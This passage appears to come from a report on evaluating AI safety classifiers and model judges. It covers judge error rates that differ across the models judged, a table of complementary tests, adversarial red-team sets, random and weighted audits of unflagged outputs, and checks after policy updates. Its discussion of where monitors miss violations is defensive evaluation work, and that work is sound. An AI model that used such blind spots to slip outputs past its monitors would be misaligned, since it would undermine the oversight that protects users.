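*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it judges. Fiedler measured *r* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, on two models' answers to exam questions. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, *r* − *f* was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better at biology. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model. These judges checked whether answers were correct, but guard models varied similarly in the tests described earlier.

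### A test plan

Developers need several tests because each one can miss problems that another would find:

| Test | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of past failures | Forgetting of known violations | New kinds of violation |
| Fresh adversarial set | Weaknesses that attackers can find now | How often violations occur in ordinary use |
| Random audit of unflagged outputs | Any kind of common miss | Rare misses, unless the audit is huge |
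| Sample weighted by a second detector | Rare misses that the second detector finds suspicious | Violations that both detectors miss |
| Check after every policy update | Changes in how the classifier handles the new policy | New behaviour by users between updates |

Developers should keep the fixed set out of the training data and test every version of the classifier on all of it. Safe RLHF instead used separate test data for each round. If a classifier catches all of 300 stored violations, its miss rate for violations of that kind is below about 1% by the 3/*n* bound. Developers should count actual mistakes instead of relying on the classifier's confidence, which can stay high after a change in embeddings has made the classifier wrong.

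Uesato and colleagues also looked for failures by rerunning their agents from starting conditions that had caused failures during training. The typical humanoid agent failed after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But one humanoid agent and the driving agents handled every old condition safely and still failed in other situations. A classifier trained on replayed violations can likewise catch those violations and still miss others.

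For the adversarial set, the same attackers should spend the same time on the old and new versions of the classifier. Otherwise, a higher success rate might only mean that the attackers have improved. Developers could also train a failure predictor on what earlier classifiers missed and use it to choose which new attacks people should check first.

The random audit avoids selective labelling but finds few violations, so developers can combine audits from several weeks. In the earlier example, ten weekly audits of 10,000 outputs would find one missed violation on average. However, the combined result is an average over ten weeks, so it could hide a sudden drop in recall in the tenth.

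A second detector can help reviewers find more missed violations with the same number of labels. Suppose it marks 10,000 of the unflagged outputs as suspicious, and these include 8 of the 10 missed violations. Reviewers could read 5,000 of the suspicious outputs and 5,000 of the other 990,000. They would find about four missed violations on average, compared with 0.1 if they read 10,000 unflagged outputs at random. Each one from the suspicious group counts as two because reviewers read half of that group, so a typical estimate would be about eight missed violations, close to the true 10.

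But this sample gives a weaker guarantee than a purely random audit. If reviewers find no violations among the 5,000 less suspicious outputs they check, that group could still contain almost 600 missed violations, compared with 300 across all outputs if a purely random audit finds none. Developers should therefore keep the random audit even if they also use a weighted sample.

After each policy update, people should label a few hundred of the new policy's outputs. These labels would reveal a large change in the classifier's false-positive rate, since 500 acceptable outputs would produce about 5 false alarms at a rate of 1% and 25 at 5%. Developers could also use them to remeasure a model judge's false-positive rate before relying on the judge. The sample would be too small to measure recall, because at a violation rate of 0.1%, 500 outputs would contain a violation less than half the time.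 An altered, unsafe copy of the new policy, like those Angell and colleagues sampled from, could supply more violations in a style close to the new policy's, and people could label these to check whether the classifier still catches them.
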